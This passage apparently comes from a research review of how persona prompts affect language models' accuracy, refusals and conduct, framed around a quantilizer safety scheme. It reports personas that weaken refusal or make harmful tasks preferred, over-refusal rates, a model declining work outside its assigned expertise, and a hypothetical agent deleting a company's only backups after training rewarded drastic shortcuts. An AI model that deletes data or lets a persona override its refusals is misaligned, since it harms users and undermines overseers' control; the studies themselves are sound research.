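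Of these tasks, choosing between safer and riskier lotteries is the closest to carefulness. There the prompt usually overrode the training, reversing its effect in five of eight comparisons. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B took the riskier lottery 70% of the time, but only 24% of the time with the Thinking prompt. However, a Feeling prompt made the original model just as cautious as a Thinking prompt did, so the change did not depend on the personality described. The study used greedy decoding for the models' written answers, so their rarer answers do not appear.

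In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions concerning risk, honesty, bias and giving in to pressure, and tested the matching behavior in a separate conversation. Giving the models 30 different personas made their stated intentions more stable across conversations. However, the personas did not restore a missing link between intention and behavior in any model, and the average correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. This shows that a persona's stated intentions are a poor guide to its conduct, but not that the conduct stayed the same, because a persona could change behavior in ways those intentions fail to predict.

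Simulations of groups of people give similar but more mixed results. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the details in the prompt predicted about 70% of the variation in two models' survey answers, compared with 19% for the real people those details described, so the models' stated opinions followed the persona more closely than they should. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) put several models into one simulated social network and found that the number of comments a post drew varied more with the model that wrote it than with the persona. When four models took part, most of that effect came from one of them. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) had simulated professionals set priorities for screening a clinical trial. The association between profession and priority was 0.93 out of a possible 1 with persona descriptions and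 0.06 without them. This counts against the view because setting a priority is a decision, though a large drop is unsurprising when the descriptions were what made the professions differ.

### What changes inside the model

If a model has preferences of its own beneath every persona, researchers might find traces of them in its internal activity. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for them by repeatedly asking two models which of two tasks they preferred. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the scores from each model's internal activity.

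A probe trained on the default assistant rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for that assistant, but rated harmful tasks higher when a prompt gave the model, Gemma-3-27B, an evil persona. A similar formula based only on the conversation's text did not show this reversal, so the change probably reflects how the model evaluated the tasks, not just the words in the conversation. The evil persona's preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15), yet the assistant's probe still predicted them to some extent (+0.24). Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's internal activity for one task and subtracting it for the other controlled which task the model chose under all six personas tested.

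Part of the mechanism for ranking options seems to stay the same across personas, while the ranking itself changes. This is some evidence against the view, because choosing a task is conduct. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences towards which all the personas were pulled, and found no clear sign of one. Their evidence for a shared mechanism comes mostly from Gemma. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, adding the direction did not control choices in the same way, and a probe trained on the default assistant did not work on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

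### What the view predicts

If the view holds, at least for personas near the default, a model told to be careful should check for a backup before deleting files at nearly the same rate as a model given no persona. In a test without a no-persona condition, the careful persona should look effective, because the evaluator will credit the word "careful" for checks the model would have made anyway. Expert personas should likewise change the style of an answer more than its accuracy.

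If this view is right, a model given a bold persona should talk boldly but act with restraint. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), models played characters less faithfully the less moral the characters were. The largest drop came when characters became selfish, and models struggled most with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative". This fits the prediction, but the scores measure how well a model portrays a villain, and a model that does so unconvincingly can still do damage. Board-game and agent experiments are a better test because they record moves and commands.

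In the tail, changing the model should matter more than changing the persona. The careful administrator and the default assistant should delete the backups about equally often and in the same kinds of situations. The harmful replies should sound careful right up to the command that deletes the backups, without the early signs of carelessness that the first view predicts.

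## The view that a persona strengthens only what fine-tuning taught

Zizhao Hu, Mohammad Rostami and Jesse Thomason take a position between these two in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026). They argue that a persona prompt can change a model's behavior only by strengthening habits learned in fine-tuning, such as a professional tone, a tidy format or a tendency to refuse. In their view, the prompt adds no knowledge and interferes with the recall of facts learned in pretraining.

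### Twelve personas and six models

Hu and colleagues tested six open models. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are ordinary fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A fourth, Mixtral-8x7B, uses only part of its network for each token. The other two are small models distilled from (trained on the outputs of) DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons in writing before it answers.

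Eight of the 12 personas were specialists, such as a mathematician, a software engineer and a professional writer. The rest were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each had three versions, of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician", and the longest also described double-checking every calculation and watching for sign errors.

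The researchers measured knowledge with the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For written answers, they used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores responses to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They also counted refusals on three sets of harmful requests.

MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. On JailbreakBench, one of the collections of harmful requests, the safety monitor raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%. The distilled models refused almost nothing under any persona. A further comparison gave five of the models whichever persona matched each category of question:

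| Model | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench score | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

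### Whether the persona disturbs recall

On this view, a persona is an instruction about how to respond, so it pushes the model towards what it learned in fine-tuning and away from the facts and skills it learned from text prediction. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas consistently help with writing, role-play and safety, reduce performance on MMLU, mathematics and coding, and have larger effects in models with more thorough instruction training.

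Some of the results fit this view. Matched personas lowered the mathematics and coding scores of all three ordinary models and raised their average refusal rates. But the writer persona improved writing only in Qwen, by 0.1 points, and made it worse in Llama and Mistral. Mistral's role-play score fell from 8.60 to 7.05. Scores on science questions, which ought to depend on stored knowledge, rose by about half a point in Qwen and Llama. Each of these scores is based on ten questions, so the smaller changes may be noise.

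The MMLU losses rest on far more questions, but it isn't clear that they show a failure of recall. The researchers showed the models five worked examples and compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, instead of having the models write answers. With the helpful-assistant persona, Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to the facts should do no worse than guessing, so the persona probably made Llama favor certain letters. The same persona lowered its accuracy by only about six points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. Deleting Llama's default system message without adding a persona lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%. Any unfamiliar text in that position may therefore cause part of the damage, and longer personas contain more of it.

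The size of the persona effect also corresponds only loosely to instruction training. Averaged over all 12 personas, MMLU scores fell by 19 points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Mistral, but by over 17 for the distilled Qwen model, which Hu and colleagues describe as having lost its safety training. A stronger test would give the same personas to a base model and its fine-tuned version. If personas only amplify fine-tuning, they should have almost no effect on the base model, whereas the effect should be large if a persona selects a demonstrator.

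### Judges that reward format

A judge model can give a bad answer a high score because it looks professional, and Hu and colleagues found a clear case. When Mistral rated its own answers one at a time, those written as a mathematician scored higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But the same persona cut Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10 when the outside judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the answers. Mistral had given high scores to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. The researchers corrected this in their training method, but their MT-Bench scores still come from a judge that rates answers one at a time. This makes the gains in tone and format less certain than the losses in mathematics, which the bias would tend to hide. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, also found that expert roles raised judged depth, lowered clarity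 and hardly changed accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also say they have not tested their method on models of 70 billion parameters or more. Larger models don't seem to gain much accuracy from personas either. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found no reliable improvement on PhD-level questions. But newer results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and made a copy of each without the role. They added the same checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to both versions. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the persona reduced the share of replies that met every constraint by 17 to 30 percentage points.

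Following explicit instructions is one of the main things fine-tuning teaches, so a persona that amplified fine-tuning should have improved instruction following, but it got worse. A judge's taste cannot explain the drop, because a program checked the constraints, and the longer replies that personas produce did not explain it either. The personas did make the content of most models' answers more expert, and this gain held with a different judge and after a correction for length. Hu and colleagues could answer that the persona amplifies one trained habit, writing like a thorough professional, which interferes with another, following instructions. But almost any result would fit that account unless they predict in advance which habit will prevail.

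### What the safety monitor was told

The increase on JailbreakBench is 14 more refusals among 79 prompts. This is the study's most direct evidence that a persona changes conduct, but the description of the safety monitor includes instructions as well as a job. The long version tells the model to explain why a dangerous request is a problem and mentions "maintaining firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". A model that refuses more after reading this may simply be following instructions. The five-token version, "You are a safety monitor", is a fairer test, although that title also names the behavior being measured.

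Personas did not generally strengthen refusal. The average refusal rate across all 12 was within one percentage point of the default in each of the three ordinary models. This average may hide effects in both directions, because it includes the compliant assistant, whose description discourages refusals. Still, it shows that a professional role doesn't automatically bring out a model's trained caution, and a careful chemist or administrator is more like the other specialists than like a safety monitor.

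Other experiments have found personas that weaken refusal. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), either of two personas sharply reduced refusal in a psychology experiment about group favoritism. Internal measurements in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) suggest that persona and refusal are separate mechanisms and that persona can suppress refusal. Personas can therefore weaken trained behavior as well as strengthen it.

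Hu and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. JailbreakBench has harmless prompts that could test it alongside 100 harmful ones (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025), but the study's refusal figures cover only harmful requests. The MT-Bench questions are harmless but ordinary, and over-refusal mostly shows up with requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Without such requests, the results don't show whether a model recognizes danger better or refuses more of everything. The second is a real possibility, because *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with personas at first refused more harmless requests while also complying with more harmful ones.

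### The models that refused nothing

The distilled models seem to offer the clearest support for the amplification account. Hu and colleagues say that distillation erased these models' safety training, which would leave a persona with no caution to amplify.

However, the same two models do refuse in other experiments. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted replies containing typical refusal phrases and found that each model refused 52% of harmful requests on JailbreakBench with no special prompt. On HarmBench, another of the collections that Hu and colleagues used, the rates were 37.5% and 46.5%. Phrase counts are crude, but a separate safety classifier also rated 53% and 67% of the JailbreakBench replies as safe.

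The zeros may come from the way Hu and colleagues measured refusals. They stopped every reply after 256 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily use that many before it begins its answer. Each model also normally judged whether its own replies were refusals, answering yes or no. A distilled model may have started reasoning instead of giving that answer.

These models may have inherited some caution from their teacher. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek-R1 had safety training but its small copies have none on record. The copies learned from about 800,000 of its outputs, and whether they refused often depended on the first sentence of their reasoning. They tended to refuse if that sentence presented the crime as something another person was asking about, and to help if it presented the crime as something the model itself was trying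 to work out.

A persona can bring out this caution if it is placed at the start of the model's reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested three R1-distilled Qwen models that refused fewer than 20% of unsafe requests. Their refusal rates rose by more than 40 percentage points when the researchers began the models' reasoning with the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." The two larger models answered nearly as many harmless requests as before, and the smallest somewhat fewer. The added sentence describes a character and doesn't mention refusing. The result fits the idea that a persona brings out what training taught, but it fits equally well with the idea that a persona selects a more scrupulous speaker.

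### Using a persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, is meant to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona, then compares the two answers in both orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times. The researchers then train a small set of additional weights to reproduce the winning answers with no persona in the prompt, along with a gate that switches those weights on or off depending on the question. In Qwen, this left MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised average refusals to 63.7%, about half the gain from the persona prompts. Llama's refusals stayed at 52.9%, so it kept none of the gain. The drawback for a quantilizer is that PRISM selects for the quality of ordinary answers and does not check for rare harmful ones.

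### A demonstrator made of trained habits

We can write the idea of amplification as a formula by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Let P₀(a) be the base model's probability of action a, and P₁(a) the fine-tuned model's probability by default. The ratio r(a) = P₁(a)/P₀(a) is the factor by which fine-tuning changed that action. With a persona of strength k:

P(a | persona) ∝ P₀(a) × r(a)ᵏ

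At k = 1 the formula gives the default behavior, and a larger k exaggerates every change fine-tuning made. The formula is only an illustration, and Hu and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

Suppose that fine-tuning raised the chance that a model asks before deleting files from 40% to 80%, and cut the chance that it clears temporary files without asking from 60% to 20%. With k = 2, the model asks first 96% of the time. How often it deletes the company's only backups depends on what fine-tuning did to that particular action:

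| Effect of fine-tuning on deleting the backups | Base model | Default | With the persona | Quantilizer's ceiling at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| No change | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Ten times more common | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 170 |

In ordinary testing, the model would behave with the same care in every row. The last row could arise if developers had rewarded the model for finishing tasks and so made drastic shortcuts more likely. A persona might instead strengthen only the habits related to its description. Telling the model to be "careful" would then leave its tendency to take drastic shortcuts unchanged, but it still could not add a precaution that training never taught.

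If this account is right, the imagined demonstrator is the default assistant with some of its habits exaggerated, and it is cautious only about the dangers that developers thought to train against. Fine-tuning likely missed many of the harms that the proxy score also leaves out, so the model would have little caution about them for the word "careful" to strengthen.

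## Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

Telling a language model to be an expert usually changes its average score very little on questions with an answer key, and telling it to be ignorant sometimes lowers the score. Researchers have tested accuracy so often partly because it is easy to mark. Accuracy does not measure safety, since a plan can rest on correct facts and still do harm. But an imagined expert should at least know what an expert knows, and the three views disagree about whether a prompt can make that happen.

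### The early gains

Basil and colleagues note that developer guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested assigning the model a role. Some of the best-known evidence for the practice comes from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph about the ideal expert for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer as that person. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and rated the expert's answer better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer better 23% of the time.

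These figures measure preference, and nobody counted errors. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a sign of thoroughness, but a judge model may favor longer answers even when they are no better. The persona paragraphs also contained more than a role. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the expert was a physicist who could describe a nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons orbiting it in shells, which is most of the answer. GPT-3.5 had in effect written itself an outline, which might help even without a persona. The 2024 replication attempt *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* tested the method on accuracy and found an average gain of 1% on reasoning tests, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

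Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, used a two-stage prompt to establish the role. On most of 12 tests, this prompt scored higher than either the question alone or the question with the standard instruction "Let's think step by step". They suggest that the role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. If so, the role could improve accuracy without changing which demonstrator the model imagines, and the gain should be smaller in newer models that already reason before answering.

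### Experts compared with no persona

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from software engineer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone, and a few lowered it, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. Most made no significant difference. Larger models were no more responsive to roles. Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which we would not expect if the role supplied the knowledge.

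Using the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, but the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random. The possible gain is also less impressive than it sounds, because using the answer key to choose the best of 162 attempts at a four-choice question would produce high accuracy even if the attempts were guesses.

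Any change of wording can change a score, so a difference between "lawyer" and no persona may have nothing to do with law. To measure this effect, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested 162 personas alongside 30 wordings of a single role, "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Scores varied more among the personas than among the paraphrases in all seven models and on every test. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". GPT-4 had the smallest gap between its best and worst personas, 4.58 points.

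The choice of persona does affect accuracy, sometimes in ways we would expect if the model were imitating the person described, or a stereotype of that person. On MMLU, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education. On TruthfulQA, which includes questions about superstitions, the atheist persona was among the ten most accurate in every model and scored higher than all the religious ones.

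The results for experts depend on the comparison. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts (the personas, the paraphrases and no persona) by accuracy averaged over the models:

| Subject | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert | The same experts on all of MMLU, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 75th |
| Computer science | 22nd | 23rd | 5th | 60th |
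| Psychology | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 56th |
| Health | 1st | 59th | 4th | 91st |

Lawyer personas did much better on law than on the whole test, so expertise in the right subject beats expertise in the wrong one. But the advantage over using no persona is slight and unreliable, and on the whole test the prompt without a persona scored highest. This helps explain why the matching expert scored highest in the earlier study by Salewski and colleagues, which compared experts with one another and had no run without a persona.

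### What a persona ought to do

Before measuring anything, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, set out what a good persona prompt should achieve. Let M(p, T) be the model's score on task T with persona p. They use three measures:

Advantage(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(no persona, T)

Robustness(T) = the lowest Advantage(p, T) among personas with irrelevant details

Fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

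An expert's advantage should be at least zero. Robustness should be exactly zero, because a name or a favorite color has no bearing on algebra. Fidelity should be positive, and it applies to sets of personas that ought to differ, such as people with more and less education. It is a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) that ignores the size of the differences, so three personas that score 70.0%, 70.1% and 70.2% in the expected order get a perfect 1. However, the researchers only counted correlations that held up when they resampled the answers.

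They tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. This standard is lenient because it also counts drops too small to be significant. Llama-3.1-70B met it on every task when the persona was written for the particular question, but improved on at most 37% of tasks. With very specialized expert personas, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

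Specialized personas written for each question raised accuracy on average, while fixed ones such as "You are an expert in biology" had no significant effect. The gain may come from hints rather than more precise expertise, because a persona written by someone who has read the question can reveal how to answer it. For example, "an expert in elastic collisions" names the relevant physics. In one task, the model must rely on a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. One sample persona for that task is an expert in applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for doing the task.

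The irrelevant details did more harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favorite colors. These had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Luck explains some of this, though not a rate of 59% or drops of almost 30 points, because the measure takes the worst result in each set. If color made no difference but each of the six colors had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about one task in seven would still show a significant drop.

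Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their work helped only the two largest, which have at least 70 billion parameters, and made the smaller ones worse. These results are in tension with the advice of Hubinger and Kang and their colleagues, who recommend long, detailed descriptions because more evidence identifies the author more precisely. They were writing mainly about base models. In a fine-tuned model, each added detail may also change the answers in unintended ways.

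The relevant details had small effects. Across all the models, accuracy rose by about 0.7 points for each level of education, 0.8 for each level of specialization and 0.2 for each step closer to the right field. By these estimates, a college-educated persona scores about 2.8 points above an uneducated one, and an expert in the right field scores 0.4 points above an expert in an unrelated one.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

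Both of those studies recorded one greedy answer per question. Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School instead sampled 25 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some prompts described a "world-class expert" in a subject, while others described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

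No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher with all five expert personas and gained 8.9 points with the engineering expert (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues attribute the result to a quirk of that one model.

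The baseline in these comparisons was the science test's default system message, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The study therefore shows that "world-class expert" adds little beyond "very intelligent", but it can't show what either phrase adds to an empty prompt. That limitation matters less because Zheng and colleagues compared roles with the question alone and found no gain either.

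The ignorant personas are the better test of whether a prompt selects a demonstrator. On the science questions, all three (the layperson, the young child and the toddler) lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler lowered GPT-4o's. The toddler and the layperson also lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro. But the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points. Some of the losses may also come from models following instructions, since a prompt that describes someone who "sometimes mixes things up" comes close to asking for mistakes. The layperson prompt is a fairer test because it only describes someone without special training.

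Mismatched expertise had a stronger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt made it an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually because it said it lacked the expertise. Its knowledge hadn't changed, but it responded as a historian might when asked about quantum mechanics. Unlike most other results in this section, this one concerns whether the model will answer rather than whether its answers are correct.

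A quantilizer would remove much of that modesty. If refusals earn a low proxy score, it discards them all and picks from the trials in which the historian answered anyway. Selecting for completed tasks removes any caution that consists of declining tasks outside the demonstrator's competence.

### Newer models and longer answers

There seems to be no large multiple-choice test of expert personas on models released in 2026. The closest recent result is from Ku (2026), *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, which tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong answers. With this prompt, GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.6% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%, though neither had much room to improve. Two small models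 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much more room, but one rose from 56.7% to 57.9% and the other fell from 63.2% to 61.7%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, the personas of four real experts, including the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy. In engineering tasks with planted problems, the model found 94% to 97% of the problems with or without a persona. The personas therefore did not greatly reduce the share of problems found, but that share was already too high to rise much.

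Kassis also asked 20 obscure questions about positions the experts had taken in public. Without a persona, the model never attributed a wrong position to an expert, although it often failed to give the right one. With a one-line persona, it gave a wrong position in one to three answers, depending on the grader. With a longer profile that the model had written from memory, it did so in three or four. These numbers are small, and using four graders doesn't make the sample larger. But the result is worrying for a quantilizer, because in these cases the model made a confident mistake with the expert persona where it had admitted ignorance without one.

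Xiao and colleagues tested longer answers, which are harder to mark. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert prompt raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More closely matched experts raised depth and lowered clarity further, and scored 4.01 or less for accuracy. Expert prompts did best on requests for advice, especially about medicine and psychology, and worst on requests to explain a concept. They added caution, which a worried patient may want, but mostly added jargon to explanations of topics such as how interest rates affect inflation.

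Ji and colleagues describe a case in which a role seems to have led the model to use relevant knowledge. A user wanted code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model also warned that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can harm a patient with a brain injury. The prompt didn't mention fluids, so the warning added information rather than just changing the tone. However, this is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their point.

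The same tendency to be specific can lead a model to make things up. Ji and colleagues examined 321 replies in which the largest Qwen model, playing a role, had made unsupported claims. About a third involved statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions. Across models, the increase in unsupported detail was no longer significant after accounting for the replies' greater length, so the role seems to add unsupported claims by making the model write more.

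### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from extracting the answer. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combined an expert role with step-by-step thinking in 20 older models and report gains of up to 44 points. If those gains reflected knowledge, they would overturn most of the findings above. The details suggest otherwise:

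| Model | Test | Question alone | Step-by-step instruction | Expert role and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B | Algebra, multiple choice | 20.9% | 23.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma3 12B | School arithmetic, numerical answers | 86.2% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemma3 12B | Basic science, multiple choice | 85.4% | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| Phi4 14B | Basic science, multiple choice | 73.2% | 64.6% | 40.0% |
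| GPT-4.1 | Basic science, multiple choice | 79.4% | 87.2% | 94.4% |

The algebra questions have five options, so Gemma's score without a role was about what guessing would give, although the same model solved 86% of the arithmetic problems. Its basic science score also fell by about half when it was prompted to think step by step, which is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. A program searched each reply for the answer, and the prompts probably changed how often Gemma stated its choice in a form the program could find. On the arithmetic test, where the program looked for a number, adding the role changed the scores of nine of the larger models by less than four points.

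The result also depends on the baseline, as the Wharton study shows, and on the grader. Ji and colleagues used a judge model to score how correct the content of each reply was. With a persona, the score rose from 4.28 to 4.50 for GPT-5.4 and fell from 4.05 to 3.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When judge models from other companies scored a sample of the replies, the overall effect on correctness was positive with some judges and negative with others, but expert depth rose with all of them. A study based on a judge's overall preference can therefore find a large benefit from personas while a study with an answer key finds none, even if both measured correctly.

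A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. The personas of an emergency physician and an emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on routine ones, so the effects largely cancelled out over all cases. A persona that only made the model more likely to send patients to hospital would produce the same pattern without any gain in medical knowledge.

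Describing the physician as "cautious" or "bold" did not reliably control how often models called cases emergencies. With the cautious physician, two models did so more often than with the bold one, and two others did so less often. This suggests that one adjective may not be enough to make an imagined demonstrator safe.

Basil and colleagues also saw large swings on single questions, although their averages barely changed. Some of these swings must be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 trials will differ by more than about 28 percentage points one time in 20. With 198 questions, up to ten could swing that far by chance. More trials on the same questions would show which swings were real.

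### Why competence falls more easily than it rises

If a persona selects a demonstrator, we should expect ignorant personas to lower accuracy more than expert personas raise it. Suppose 95% of the authors a model would imitate by default are well informed and answer 80% of questions correctly, while the rest answer 30% correctly. The default accuracy would then be 77.5%. A prompt that removed every ignorant author would raise it to only 80%, but one that made half the authors ignorant would lower it to 55%. The null results for experts are therefore compatible with this view, and the effects of education and the historian's refusals support it.

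Models given ignorant personas perform better than this view predicts. A real toddler would do no better than guessing on PhD-level physics, yet the toddler persona significantly lowered scores on the science test in only two of the six models. The view also doesn't explain why a favorite color should make a model worse at mathematics. It could explain any result if we allowed it assumptions such as that people who announce their favorite color tend to write carelessly.

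Expert prompts make answers sound deeper but leave scores about the same, which fits the view that a persona sets only the voice. The 38-point gap in GPT-3.5 and the losses from ignorant personas contradict a strict version of that view, because they show that a persona can also change which answers the model chooses. The view is more plausible if limited to personas close to the default assistant, such as a careful expert.

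The idea that personas strengthen trained habits at the expense of recall has less support. Its main evidence is the MMLU losses that Hu and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues tested one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from the same source and found it insensitive to all 162 of their roles. One of Ku's distilled models, which had lost accuracy in the MMLU experiment, lost none on the law test when it could reason before answering. The tests and prompts differed, but a persona that blocked access to stored facts should have lowered accuracy in these experiments too. The other half of the idea, that a persona can't add knowledge, fits nearly all the results.

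For a quantilizer, an expert persona's effect on the task at hand matters more than its average effect over many questions, because each task has its own base distribution. A persona with no average effect may still make the model worse at that task, and Zheng and colleagues could not reliably predict when a role would help. Even 25 trials per question, as in the Wharton study, can miss an error that occurs 11% of the time.

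## Do personas change refusals and harmful replies?

A persona that leaves accuracy unchanged could still change which requests a model refuses and how much harm its replies do. Researchers measure these effects in three ways:

- Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.
- Unprompted toxicity is insulting or hateful text in reply to a request that did not call for it.

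### Why the three measures come apart

A model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" will decline to help with a frozen computer program, yet it may still answer a politely worded question about fraud. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured the first two rates in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). Five of the models show how widely the combinations vary:

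| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

These figures compare different models without personas. Within a single model, a new prompt can still move both rates at once.

For a quantilizer, unprompted harm matters most. Nobody asks the server agent to delete the backups, so a good record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence about whether the agent will delete them. Toxicity tests do measure unrequested harm, although an insult is much milder than a lost backup.

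If refusals earn the lowest proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can refuse a request only when the model refuses that request more than 99% of the time. The safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53% to 71% across a set of requests. If it did the same on a single request, the quantilizer would still never refuse it.

### Toxic personas, then and now

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave 90 personas to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The personas included dictators, journalists and athletes, as well as plain descriptions such as "a good person". The system message told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy their style and words. The researchers then asked it to say something, usually something bad, about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. They sampled five replies for each combination,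 scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automated tool, and recorded the highest score. They also estimated how often the model responded at all when asked for toxic text.

| Persona | Toxicity | Requests for toxic text answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
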